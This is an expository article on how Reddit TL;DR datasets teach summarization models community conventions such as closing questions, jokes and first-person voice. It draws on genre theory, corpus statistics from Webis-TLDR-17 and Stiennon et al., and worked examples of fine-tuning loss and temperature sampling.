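# How training examples written by an online community teach a model that community's conventions instead of the intended task

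## Background: demonstrations, preferences and the idea of a genre

Language models produce text by predicting what comes next, and developers often train them on writing that an online community made for its own purposes. Reddit, for example, is a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. Users who write long posts there often add a short version headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", and researchers have collected these as examples of summarization. A model trained on them learns to shorten a post, but it also learns how Reddit users write TL;DRs, including habits that have little to do with summarizing.

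Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, print one such post with three summaries, and chose it because it is short. In the post, from r/dating_advice, a 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met the new girl at a festival a few days earlier, they have friends in common, and he found it very hard to ask her out. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, in weather too poor for swimming, and he does not know what to bring or what they should do there. He is nervous and excited, asks for tips and thanks his readers.

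The poster's TL;DR keeps the beach, his fear and his questions about what to bring and what to do. It leaves out the girl, the festival and the bicycles. It is also slightly misleading on its own. A "first date after 3 years in a relationship" sounds like a man returning to dating after a break-up, and "terrified" is stronger than the post, where he is a bit scared. This matters little to a Reddit user, who can read the full story on the same page.

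A model trained on TL;DRs like this one produced the next summary. It mentions a beach date with a girl the poster met a few days ago, then asks what he should bring and what they should do. It leaves out his nervousness and the fact, given in the post's title, that this is his first date. Like the poster's version, it is written in the first person, opens without a grammatical subject, and closes with questions to other Reddit users.

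The last summary comes from a model of the same size after further training on human judgements, and it covers more. It includes that the date is his first ever and is tomorrow, that they are cycling, and that he is a bit nervous and excited and wants tips. It leaves out the girl and the festival. It is still a shorter post by the same man, written as "I" and ending with thanks. The request for tips and the thanks both appear in the original post, so the model may have copied them from there instead of learning them from other TL;DRs, and we can't tell which from one example. An outsider's summary would read more like "A 20-year-old man who is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his first date, with a girl he met at a festival, asks what to bring and do."

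### The training stages

Stiennon and colleagues first pretrained both models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Pretraining produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but is not yet specialized for a particular task.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much narrower set of texts. Each item is a demonstration, an input paired with a human-written output that the model learns to reproduce. Here the input was the subreddit name, the title and the post, followed by the label "TL;DR:", and the output was what the poster had written after it. The researchers kept 123,169 posts from a collection of about three million, choosing subreddits that general readers would understand and TL;DRs between 24 and 48 tokens long. Researchers call the human-written output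 a reference, whether they use it for training or as a standard for comparison.

In the preference stage, the researchers showed a post and two summaries of it to labellers, people paid to compare or rate outputs, and asked which summary was better. They used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any summary a score predicting what the labellers would choose. The summarizing model then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the summarizing model to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

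This last round started from the supervised model, and its training objective included a KL penalty, a term that lowers the model's reward as it moves away from the supervised version. A habit such as writing in the first person was therefore already present when the preference stage began, and nothing in the training particularly discouraged it unless the labellers' choices went against it. Those choices did reward other changes, and labellers rated the resulting summaries higher on every measure, especially coverage, which is how much of a text's important information the summary contains. The extra details in the last beach summary fit that result.

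The intended task is what the developer wants the model to do, which may differ from what the demonstrations show. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the best possible summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and they judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Someone adding a TL;DR to a Reddit post is writing for a reader who also has the post.

### Genre and discourse community

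A genre is a recognised kind of text that a community uses for a shared purpose, with expected contents and form. Carolyn Miller, who studies rhetoric, helped shape the modern use of the word with her 1984 article "Genre as Social Action". *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)* repeats her definition of genres as "typified rhetorical actions based in recurrent situations". An action is rhetorical when somebody uses words to affect somebody else, and typified when people have come to recognise it as an example of a familiar kind. Miller told NC State (2014), her university's news site, that she wanted a definition based on action because rhetoric is an attempt to influence someone, and content and structure alone do not capture that.

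Miller's test case was the Environmental Impact Statement, a document that the US Congress has required for major federal projects since 1969. Agencies had produced about 10,000 of them by 1975. The documents shared a name, had similar form and content, and were written for an occasion defined by law. Miller concluded that they were still not a rhetorical genre, because their scientific, legal and administrative demands conflicted and readers could not take the documents as one meaningful act.

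The label "TL;DR" shows where a text appears and what its writer calls it, but anyone who collects training data by that label can't assume that every writer uses it for the same purpose. Miller and Dawn Shepherd found something similar with blogs. Personal blogs and public-affairs blogs both had links, brevity and reverse date order, yet people wrote personal blogs to disclose and define themselves and public-affairs blogs to take part in civic life. Miller and Shepherd concluded that the blog is a medium that can hold several genres. The TL;DR could also hold several, with writers using it to ask for advice in one subreddit and to deliver a punchline in another.

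The linguist John Swales tied genres to the groups that use them. *The Concept of Discourse Community* (Swales, 1990) defines a discourse community as a group with broadly agreed public goals and ways for its members to communicate, which they use to exchange information and feedback. The group also has one or more genres, some vocabulary of its own, and enough experienced members to survive the arrival of novices. Swales's main example was a circle of about 320 enthusiasts for Hong Kong stamps. Café owners who do the same work and write the same kinds of message but never interact are not a discourse community.

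A subreddit such as r/dating_advice fits these conditions fairly well. Its members ask for and give advice, they communicate in comment threads, and regulars read the abbreviation "20M" in the beach post as a 20-year-old male. Reddit as a whole fits less well, since its users have few goals in common. A TL;DR dataset comes from an uneven mixture of communities. Of the training posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, 54 per cent came from r/relationships.

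Swales grew uneasy with the way teachers kept applying conditions he had written before social media existed. His 2016 paper, *Reflections on the concept of discourse community*, loosened them and added two more, both useful for thinking about TL;DRs. The new conditions are that members develop a sense of what does not need saying, and values about what counts as good and less good work. He doubted that the concept was a robust social construct, but defended it as a way to notice expectations that otherwise look ordinary.

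His definition of genre, which Schneider reproduces in a blog post, is a class of communicative events that share some set of communicative purposes. Under this definition, expert members of the community recognise those purposes, which shape the structure of the text and limit the choice of content and style. Analysts in this tradition divide a text into moves, which are passages that each serve the overall purpose in a particular way. The textbook chapter *Genre in Linguistic Traditions* gives his best-known case, the introduction to a research article, in which writers establish a territory, establish a niche within it and then occupy the niche. The poster's TL;DR about the beach has three moves: he states his situation, says how he feels and asks for help. The supervised model's version omits the feeling, while the version from the preference stage includes all three moves and adds thanks.

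Miller and Swales disagree somewhat about where purposes come from. Analysts who follow Swales usually take a community and its goals as given and work from there to the text. For Miller, a genre also helps create the occasion for its use. *Genre in Rhetorical and Sociological Traditions*, a companion chapter, quotes her remark that people who learn a genre learn "what ends we may have". On this view, a Reddit user who knows about TL;DRs comes to see a long post as needing one, and a joke or a question as a possible way to provide it. Swales's approach has a practical advantage for studying training data, because an analyst can count moves.

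*Genre in Linguistic Traditions* describes how Swales, in later work with Inger Askehave, came to see a genre's purposes as layered, with some that an institution would not officially acknowledge. Jokes can also belong to a genre without being its stated purpose. Swales studied humour in dissertation defences and argued that it helps the serious business by creating an informal, cooperative mood.

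### Register and convention

Linguists who count words and grammatical forms in large collections of text usually work with register. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. Its features are pervasive (they occur throughout the texts, and more often than in other registers) and functional (the situation explains them). Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other. News reports contain few of these forms because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to discuss personal feelings. The two registers differ in how often these forms occur, and establishing that requires a representative sample of texts.

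Biber and Conrad use "genre" for a different view of the same texts. A genre feature helps to build a complete text and may occur only once in it, often at the beginning or the end, like the formula that closes a letter. Such features are often conventional and need not have a function. In the beach summaries, the first-person pronouns are a register feature, and the "thanks" at the end of the last summary is a genre feature. The closing question is both. Questions are frequent in interactive writing, which a count of question marks would show, but the habit of ending with one can be found only by looking at where the questions occur.

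A convention is a common feature of writing in a genre, such as ending with a joke or a question. Conventions include features that serve a purpose for the community and those that are merely customary. Some writers call them genre norms.

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) note that language-processing researchers more often say "genre" for what corpus linguists call a register. They pretrained small models on web text sorted by register and found that the choice of register changed what the models could do. A model trained only on instructions and recipes did well on physical reasoning but barely beat random guessing on tests of world knowledge. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether each model also wrote in the manner of its register. The results show that sorting training text into good and bad misses differences that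 affect the model.

### What a demonstration leaves unmarked

A demonstration shows a task as one community performs it for its own readers, without marking which features belong to the task. A developer who trains a model on the beach post and the poster's TL;DR means the pair as an example of summarizing. It is an equally good example of restating the poster's question in fewer words, or of writing what a young man on r/dating_advice would put after "TL;DR". If the other pairs in the dataset follow the same conventions, adding more of them does not help distinguish these tasks.

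Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why imitating human text is not enough to produce good text. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for assigning probability to every demonstration, including poor ones. These problems concern mistakes and low quality, but an imported convention can cause trouble even when the demonstration is excellent of its kind.

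About 6.6 per cent of the training posts came from r/tifu, where users tell stories about their own blunders. A TL;DR there that delivers a punchline and omits half the plot may be what readers enjoy, and so good work by that community's values, but a person who has only the summary may not learn what happened. The phrase about three years in a relationship, by contrast, is loose wording that the poster would probably agree to correct. Ordinary data cleaning looks for faults of that sort and can remove them while leaving the jokes in place. Keeping only the TL;DRs that Reddit users liked best might make jokes more common in the training data.

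Some conventions also serve the intended task. The poster's closing question shows what he wants, which any good summary of his post should include. Writing in the first person is optional, and thanking readers uses up part of a 48-token limit without adding information. Which conventions are worth keeping depends on who will read the summary and whether they can see the post. The developer has to supply that information because the demonstrations don't contain it.

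## What Reddit users do when they write a TL;DR

"Too long; didn't read" began as a complaint from readers who had given up on a long message. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Merriam-Webster traces the phrase to 2002, when people used it on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Dictionary.com still lists this use, with the note "usually considered rude". Writers of long posts later began adding a short version themselves to avoid the complaint. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) call this "anticipatory obedience" and describe the result as a courtesy to readers.

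Some subreddits require a TL;DR. In r/tifu, every post must end with one that describes the poster's blunder and its consequences, and posts that break the rules are removed. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018) introduced a dataset of r/tifu posts that relies on this rule and on another requiring an informative title. The dataset treats each title as a short summary and each TL;DR as a long one. A TL;DR that follows the rule is roughly what a developer would want, but the rule doesn't show how well posters comply. Its existence suggests that some posters would otherwise leave out the consequences.

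### Readers who can see the post

Someone who reads a TL;DR on Reddit has usually seen the post's title and the name of the subreddit, so the writer can leave out anything those already make clear. A reader who wants more detail can scroll up to the post.

A TL;DR on Reddit can be a plain summary or a joke. In *The Virtual Campfire*, a linguistics diploma thesis at the University of Vienna, Ostner (2017) examined about 700,000 words of stories from r/AskReddit, where one user asks a question and others answer, often with anecdotes. "TL;DR" appeared 117 times, more than twice as often as "lol". According to Ostner, some storytellers use it to give a matter-of-fact summary, such as one about two college neighbours who dropped out with poor grades, one of them after starting an argument with racist insults. Others write something short, amusing and sometimes misleading, such as "Clever canine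 counters caper".

A reader can guess from that line only that a dog foiled some sort of mischief. Ostner thinks its purpose is to persuade people to read the story, whatever it is about. The line could also serve as a closing joke for people who have just finished the story. Both purposes depend on the TL;DR appearing alongside the story.

Even a matter-of-fact TL;DR is partly an advertisement, since Ostner takes the main function of a TL;DR to be helping people who are scrolling past decide whether a story might interest them. Summarization researchers call such a summary indicative, and a good one can stop as soon as the reader knows what kind of story it is. Stiennon and colleagues wanted informative summaries, which take the place of the text.

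Ending a TL;DR with a question also makes sense, because people who post in an advice forum want replies and the TL;DR is often the last thing readers see before the comments. People who skimmed the post then know what to answer, and those who read all of it are reminded. The background can stay in the post, where a careful adviser will look for it.

### The Webis-TLDR-17 corpus

Most large collections of summaries in 2017 came from news, and Völske and colleagues wanted something more varied. They started with nearly all of Reddit from 2006 to 2016, both submissions (posts that open a discussion) and comments (replies). They first searched for the letters "tl" and "dr" with at most three characters between them. People spell the abbreviation in many ways, so the researchers checked examples of the 100 most frequent variants and kept 33 that reliably introduced a summary. They then removed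 posts by bots, some of which write automatic TL;DRs for other people's posts.

Finally, they split each post at the TL;DR and treated the text before it as the content and the text after it as the summary. They discarded posts with more than one TL;DR, posts whose summary was not shorter than the content, and posts with fewer than two words of content or an empty summary.

| Posts remaining after each step | Submissions | Comments |
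|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 286,168,475 | 1,659,361,605 |
| Contains "tl" and "dr" close together | 2,081,363 | 3,755,345 |
| Contains one of the 33 spellings | 2,002,684 | 3,412,371 |
| Not written by a known bot | 1,894,094 | 3,379,287 |
| Splits into a content-summary pair | 1,667,129 | 2,377,372 |

The resulting corpus, Webis-TLDR-17, has about 4 million pairs from 32,778 subreddits. The last step removed 12 per cent of the remaining submissions and 30 per cent of the remaining comments. Some of the removed comments were probably TL;DRs in the old, rude sense, because a reply of only "tl;dr" has no text before or after it to pair. A complaint with a few more words around the "tl;dr" could still get through. So could a TL;DR followed by unrelated text, such as an update the poster added later, which the split would count as part of the summary. The longest summary in the corpus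 has 3,526 words.

The median TL;DR has 22 words in submissions and 15 in comments, while the median content has 269 and 144 words. A TL;DR is typically about 8 per cent as long as the content in submissions and 11 per cent in comments. The paper's text swaps these two percentages, but the median lengths fit the order given here. Longer posts tend to have longer TL;DRs, with a correlation of 0.40 for submissions and 0.35 for comments. Post length accounts for only about an eighth to a sixth of the variation in TL;DR length, and much of the rest must come from the writer, the subreddit and the purpose.

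As a last check, Völske and colleagues reviewed 1,000 random pairs and found 95 per cent of them "correct", a word they don't define. Their earlier spot-checks tested whether the filters selected the right material, so "correct" most likely means that a person wrote the second text as a TL;DR for the first. It can't mean that 95 per cent are summaries an outsider could rely on, because the researchers also report that users write TL;DRs to ask questions, seek help, pass judgement and draw conclusions. A post paired with a TL;DR that only asks which product to buy is correctly extracted, but the TL;DR may be a poor summary. Even if "correct" refers only to extraction, a 5 per cent error rate would leave about 200,000 faulty pairs in the corpus.

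### True summaries, questions and swearing

Völske and colleagues considered "true" summaries the most important type for training, and they proposed simple tests for sorting the corpus into categories. One TL;DR can belong to several categories or to none.

To estimate the number of true summaries, the researchers extracted noun phrases, such as "the plumber" or "our cat", from each text and its TL;DR, and kept the pairs that shared at least one. Only 966,430 pairs passed, or 24 per cent of the corpus. The rate was 35 per cent for submissions and 16 per cent for comments, perhaps partly because comments are shorter and so have fewer chances of a match. The researchers call the total a lower bound because an accurate summary can use different words from the post. For example, a post about "my girlfriend" with a TL;DR about "my gf" might fail the test.

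The test also counts some TL;DRs that aren't summaries, so its result isn't strictly a "lower bound". A question or a joke about the plumber can share a noun phrase with the post just as a summary can. Nobody knows how many of the 966,430 are of this kind, so the number of true summaries could in principle be lower or higher.

A TL;DR counted as a question if it contained a question mark and at least one of 21 words. The researchers started from a standard list of interrogative words and added "can", "should", "would", "is", "could", "does" and "will". This test found 78,710 pairs, just under 2 per cent of the corpus. It would probably miss "Any advice?", which has a question mark but none of the words that a standard list would contain. It also misses requests without a question mark, such as "would like some tips". But "is" appears in so many sentences that almost any TL;DR with a rhetorical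 question could count. Requests without a question mark are probably common enough to make 2 per cent an underestimate of how often TL;DRs ask for something.

Völske and colleagues matched the TL;DRs against a list of more than 500 offensive English words and found 299,145 vulgar summaries, about 7 per cent of the total. This method ignores context and misses offensive remarks made in ordinary words. It also doesn't distinguish writers who repeat a swear word from their own post from those who add a new one. They thought this difference mattered because a summary may appropriately keep a post's vulgarity, but people rarely want a model to add its own.

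The first of the paper's two examples is a submission titled "Ultimate travel kit". The poster is travelling this year, has a half-litre kettle and an AeroPress (a small hand-operated coffee maker), and is looking for a grinder that fits inside the AeroPress so that everything stacks into a compact kit. The TL;DR is "What grinder would you recommend that fits in AeroPress?"

This leaves out the travelling, the kettle and the reason for the odd size requirement. A coffee enthusiast could still answer it without reading anything else, so it works well for the readers the poster had in mind. In the post as printed, the poster states that they are looking for a grinder but doesn't ask a question until the TL;DR. This pair could teach a model to turn a statement of need into a question. The example also shows that the categories are loose. The researchers use it to illustrate a question summary,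 but "AeroPress" appears in both the post and the TL;DR, so it would probably pass the test for true summaries too.

The second example is a comment about a plumber who opened the bathroom wall to install a new shower when the writer was about five. The plumber took a lunch break, came back, patched the wall and left. The family couldn't find their cat, then heard it inside the wall. The plumber returned the next day and reopened the wall, and Socrates, a black cat, came out covered in dust and filth. In the TL;DR, the plumber opens the wall, the cat climbs in, the plumber closes it, and there are "fucking meows everywhere" until the plumber returns the next day.

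This TL;DR covers the plot well and states that the cat climbed in, which the comment only implies. It leaves out the shower, the writer's age, and the cat's name and condition. It also retells a past event in the present tense and drops most of the articles, which makes the story faster and funnier. The comment itself contains no swear word, so the writer added the vulgarity for the TL;DR and put it at the comic high point. The discussion's title already mentioned somebody finding a cat after six hours with power tools, and it accompanied a picture of a cat stuck in a wall, so readers knew what sort of story to expect. A filter for vulgar language would discard this TL;DR, although an outsider would learn more from it than from the question about the grinder.

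### What outside readers made of them

The TL;DR Challenge was a competition for summarization systems that used about 3 million pairs from the corpus. *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2019) reports how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the posters' own TL;DRs alongside summaries from five competing systems and a simple baseline. Three workers judged the summaries for each of 100 random posts.

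In one task, a worker saw a post with all its summaries in random order, scored each summary from 1 to 4, and wrote a reason for each score. In the other, a worker saw a post with a single summary and gave the summary two scores from 1 to 3, one for sufficiency (whether it captured the main point) and one for writing quality.

The posters' TL;DRs scored highest on sufficiency, averaging 2.52 against 2.30 for the best system. By majority judgement, 90 of the 100 captured the main point. They averaged 2.57 for writing quality, behind two systems that scored 2.70 and 2.67 and wrote summaries about half as long. When workers compared all the summaries of a post, the posters' TL;DRs tied for first with one system.

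In their written reasons, workers reported no major problem in 178 of their 300 judgements of the posters' TL;DRs. The most common complaint was missing context (69 cases), followed by excessive simplicity (14), incoherence (12), factual errors (11) and bad grammar (10). Posters would be expected to leave out context, because their readers have the post in front of them. But short summaries tend to get this complaint whoever or whatever writes them, and workers made it more than 100 times about each of the two systems with the shortest summaries.

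Syed and colleagues print a post whose TL;DR is quite full but leaves out important context. The poster's boyfriend had arranged an expensive anniversary dinner. The poster already felt unwell but ate the whole fixed menu to avoid disappointing him, vomited afterwards and told him only that the meal was lovely. The TL;DR mentions the dinner, the vomiting, that the boyfriend doesn't know, and the poster's "horrible guilt and FOMO" (fear of missing out). It doesn't mention that the poster felt unwell beforehand and decided to keep eating. Someone who read only the TL;DR might blame the restaurant and would not understand why the poster feels guilty.

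The workers, however, always had the post. They could see what a TL;DR left out, but they could also use the post to understand one that would have puzzled them on its own. Their scores may therefore overstate how well TL;DRs stand alone. The results also don't show whether questions and jokes did worse than other types. The paper calls the TL;DRs in the corpus true summaries, but the organisers acknowledge in their slides that Syed and colleagues had "no tight control of summary types".

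Two years later, Sotudeh, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2021), in *TLDR9+*, collected more than 9 million pairs of posts and TL;DRs from Reddit. They selected a smaller set, TLDRHQ, for high quality, using the overlap between each TL;DR and its post. Four in-house annotators examined 100 cases, and one matching fragment was enough for them to validate a TL;DR. This checks that a TL;DR belongs to its post, which helps remove noise, but a TL;DR can pass while leaving out most of what happened.

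The high-quality set therefore still contains TL;DRs that ask questions, including one about a nose ring. Questions tend to reuse the post's own words, so they score well on any test of overlap. Wordplay scores badly because a joke like the one about the clever canine depends on words that the storyteller would not otherwise use. Selecting TL;DRs by overlap may thus reduce the number of jokes in a dataset but not the number of questions. Sotudeh and colleagues use "high quality" to mean something closer to relevance than coverage.

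### Many communities under one name

The conventions in a dataset depend on which subreddits it draws from. Webis-TLDR-17 draws from tens of thousands, while the filtered training set that Stiennon and colleagues used draws from 29, including four about relationships. The table groups the 29 subreddits' counts by people's main reason for posting. The grouping is approximate, since people also tell stories in advice forums and ask for advice elsewhere.

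| Main reason for posting | Subreddits | Share of training posts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about a relationship | r/relationships (54.3%), r/relationship_advice (7.5%), r/dating_advice (2.4%), r/BreakUps (0.7%) | 64.9% |
| Answers to a question put to everyone | r/AskReddit | 13.2% |
| Telling a story | r/tifu (6.6%), r/pettyrevenge (0.5%) | 7.1% |
| Advice about money, law, health or life in general | r/personalfinance, r/Advice, r/legaladvice, r/askwomenadvice, r/needadvice, r/AskDocs | 6.8% |
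| Everything else | 16 others, from r/offmychest to r/Cooking | 8.1% |

More than 70 per cent of the posts come from advice forums and only about 7 per cent from the two storytelling forums, so closing questions and requests for help are likely to be much more common in this training set than punchlines. They are probably rarer in Webis-TLDR-17 as a whole, because most of its pairs are comments, whose writers have less reason to ask for help. Its overall figure of 2 per cent for questions is therefore a poor guide to a training set drawn mainly from r/relationships.

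The same caution applies to Ostner's joking TL;DRs. They come from r/AskReddit, which supplies 13 per cent of the training posts, but Ostner studied the stories people told in reply. Stiennon and colleagues used only submissions, so their r/AskReddit examples come from people asking questions, who write for a different purpose.

Linguists have found differences of this sort in other parts of Reddit. *Digital debating cultures* (Messerli, Dayter and colleagues, 2025) describes norms at the level of the whole site, the subreddit and the individual post. The study divided 18 posts from r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, into rhetorical moves, much as Swales did for research articles. Every post had a fixed opening label and a short statement of the opinion, which the forum requires. In 61 per cent of the posts, the poster conceded something to the other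 side, and 22 per cent ended by inviting replies. A model trained to treat these opening statements as summaries would learn to reduce any text to an opinion.

Comments of the same length can also serve different purposes in different subreddits. Messerli and colleagues present research by Aatu Liimatta, who found that words such as "I" were most frequent in the shortest comments in most of the subreddits studied. In r/AskReddit, these words stayed frequent in long comments too, because people there use them to tell stories about themselves.

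Linguists have written little about TL;DRs themselves. The closest thing to a study of their humour is a few pages on joking TL;DRs in Ostner's thesis about spoken language in online stories. Ostner gives examples but does not count how many of the 117 TL;DRs were jokes. Adrienne Massanari's 2015 ethnography, which Messerli and colleagues discuss, covers play and humour on Reddit as a whole.

No study seems to have looked specifically at insider vocabulary in TL;DRs either. Ostner counted internet abbreviations and emoticons in the r/AskReddit stories and found surprisingly few. "Lol" occurred 49 times in some 700,000 words, "btw" 11 times and "brb" never, and Ostner concluded that the forum's users write rather conventionally. Those counts cover the whole stories, which are far longer than their TL;DRs, so frequent abbreviations in the TL;DRs alone would hardly change them. The counts also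 would not include specialist words such as "AeroPress", which an outsider may find harder to understand than "lol".

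## How supervised fine-tuning copies the convention with the task

In the training set of Stiennon and colleagues, the text after "TL;DR" may be a summary, a request for help or a punchline. In every case, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that each word of that text becomes more probable, given the post and the words before it.

### The training loss

For a post $x$ and a reference $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

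$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $D$ for the dataset. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what the posters wrote. Nothing in the formula refers to summarizing, coverage or what a reader needs.

Imagine that everyone in the community wrote a TL;DR for the same post, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of them who would write $y$. Adding up the logarithms gives the log probability of the whole text, so the average loss on this post is

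$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the community's TL;DRs are, and training cannot change it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the community's, and the KL penalty uses the same measure. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model would write each possible TL;DR exactly as often as the community would.

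A real dataset has only one TL;DR for each post, so the model has to estimate these shares from similar posts. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) makes this point about translation. "Hola" may appear only once in a Spanish–English dataset, translated as "Hello", but a model can learn from the rest of the data that "Hello there" is also possible.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to data from several writers and shows that the best-fitting model is the average of the writers' distributions. Under any scoring rule, a model that samples from this average will score no better than the best writer. The proof assumes that every writer is equally likely to have handled any given input. This holds only roughly for TL;DRs, because Reddit users choose where to post.

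### A mixture of summaries and jokes

Because TL;DRs come in several types, the community's distribution is a mixture:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, q_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the share of type $k$ among TL;DRs for posts like $x$, and $q_k$ describes how people word a TL;DR of that type. Fine-tuning fits both, so the model learns how to write a joke and how often to write one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 75 per cent of the TL;DRs for a certain kind of post are summaries and 25 per cent are jokes. The part of the loss that depends only on how much probability the model gives to each type is $-0.75\ln(1-j) - 0.25\ln j$, where $j$ is the model's probability of writing a joke.

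| Model's probability of joking | Loss from the choice of type |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 1.16 |
| 0% | infinite |

A developer who wants summaries would prefer the model that jokes 1 per cent of the time, but that model's loss is about twice that of the model that jokes as often as Reddit users do. A model that never joked would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to texts in the data.

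The model learns to joke a quarter of the time whether every user jokes a quarter of the time or a quarter of the users always joke. In the second case, the model is worse at summarizing than three-quarters of the people it learned from.

### Sampling and temperature

To write a summary, a program picks one token at a time from the model's probabilities. Ordinary sampling picks each token with its assigned probability, so a well-fitted model in the example would joke a quarter of the time. Developers often change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures below one shift probability toward the likelier tokens. At zero, the program always picks the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding.

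The next table applies this to the jokes and to a second invented convention, writing in the first person, which 90 per cent of writers follow. We assume that the choice of a single token determines whether an answer follows each convention.

| Temperature | Jokes | First person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes the jokes, but it also makes the model always write in the first person. If most posters leave out context, a lower temperature also makes the model always leave it out. The model therefore becomes more conventional than the community, because it drops the community's exceptions along with its rarer habits.

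Zhang and colleagues describe sampling at low temperature as a majority vote among the writers of the training data, and they tested the idea on chess. They trained three small models on online games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote tends to favour the sound move. The third model did not surpass its players, and the researchers think this is because those players' moves were less varied. A majority vote would also preserve a mistake that most players make or a habit that most posters share.

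Stiennon and colleagues used temperature zero for their final evaluations because it gave the best summaries. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature also raised ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, more than using a larger model did. Much of the variation from ordinary sampling is apparently noise that makes the summaries worse.

Greedy decoding usually suppresses minority types, but not always. Suppose 75 per cent of TL;DRs are summaries and the other 25 per cent are questions beginning with "What". The summaries begin with four different words, three of which each start 20 per cent of all TL;DRs, while the fourth starts 15 per cent. "What" is then the most likely first word, so the model writes a question even though most people wrote summaries.

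Greedy decoding also doesn't necessarily find the most likely whole text. Karan and Du (2025) show this with two-letter texts in *Reasoning with Sampling*, and the same can happen with TL;DRs. Suppose 60 per cent of the TL;DRs for a post begin with "I" and are split equally between two wordings, while the other 40 per cent all read "What should I do?" Greedy decoding starts with "I" and produces a text with a probability of 30 per cent, even though the question has a probability of 40 per cent. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that this happens because temperature acts on each token separately and ignores how likely the possible continuations are.

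The difference matters when developers use methods that search for a likely whole text, such as beam search, which extends several partial texts at once. Yoshida and colleagues show that the most likely text can be very unrepresentative, even when a model is perfectly trained. They imagine a paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts and a dataset that occasionally substitutes one of ten bad ones. If one example in a trillion is bad, the most likely text is a bad abstract, because the probability of a good one is spread over so many wordings. Ordinary sampling would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most likely outputs of real models. For the base model LLaMA-7B, the most likely response to 71 per cent of 1,000 prompts was an empty text.

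Stock phrases such as "What should I do?" have the same advantage over summaries, since many posters use exactly the same words. A joke like "Clever canine counters caper" lacks this advantage because it suits only one story. Searching for likely texts should therefore favour stock questions more than jokes.

### More data and larger models

More TL;DRs from the same subreddits help the model estimate the same distribution more accurately. In the invented example, an estimate of the share of jokes from 100 random posts would typically be wrong by about 4 percentage points. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarization work with 116,722 posts, which would reduce the error to about 0.1 percentage points. The extra posts teach the model more accurately how often people joke, but they don't train it to stop. They can still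 reduce errors that come from a poor fit, such as confusing two people in a story.

A larger model also fits the distribution more closely. Huang and colleagues found that ROUGE rose with model size, so the larger models' summaries overlapped more with the summaries the posters had written. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that appear in the post in the same order. Their base models, prompted with examples, ranged from 61 to 76 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, models with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all fell between 48 and 49 per cent. Fine-tuning apparently led models of very different sizes to reword the post to about the same degree.

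In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model to answer users' requests. They found that adding examples without making the requests more varied brought rapidly diminishing returns, while more varied requests and better answers both helped. They measured helpfulness, so the result doesn't show what happened to particular conventions, but it fits the idea that a developer has to change the kind of data to get a different kind of output.

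### What the prompt gives away

The shares in the mixture depend on the post, and the prompt helps the model predict them. The prompt in the TL;DR work names the subreddit, so the model can learn separate conventions for each community.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of posts come from an advice forum where 10 per cent of TL;DRs are jokes, and 20 per cent come from a storytelling forum where 85 per cent are jokes. Jokes still make up 25 per cent of TL;DRs overall. With ordinary sampling, the model writes jokes at each forum's own rate. At temperature zero, it writes no jokes for posts from the advice forum, but people who use it to summarize posts from the storytelling forum get only jokes. The overall share of jokes falls only to 20 per cent.

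Without the subreddit's name, the model would still treat posts differently, because their text contains other clues to the subreddit. For example, Huang and colleagues print a post from r/tifu whose title begins with "TIFU", and a request for advice about a boyfriend is easy to recognise without a label. The name matters more when the text is ambiguous.

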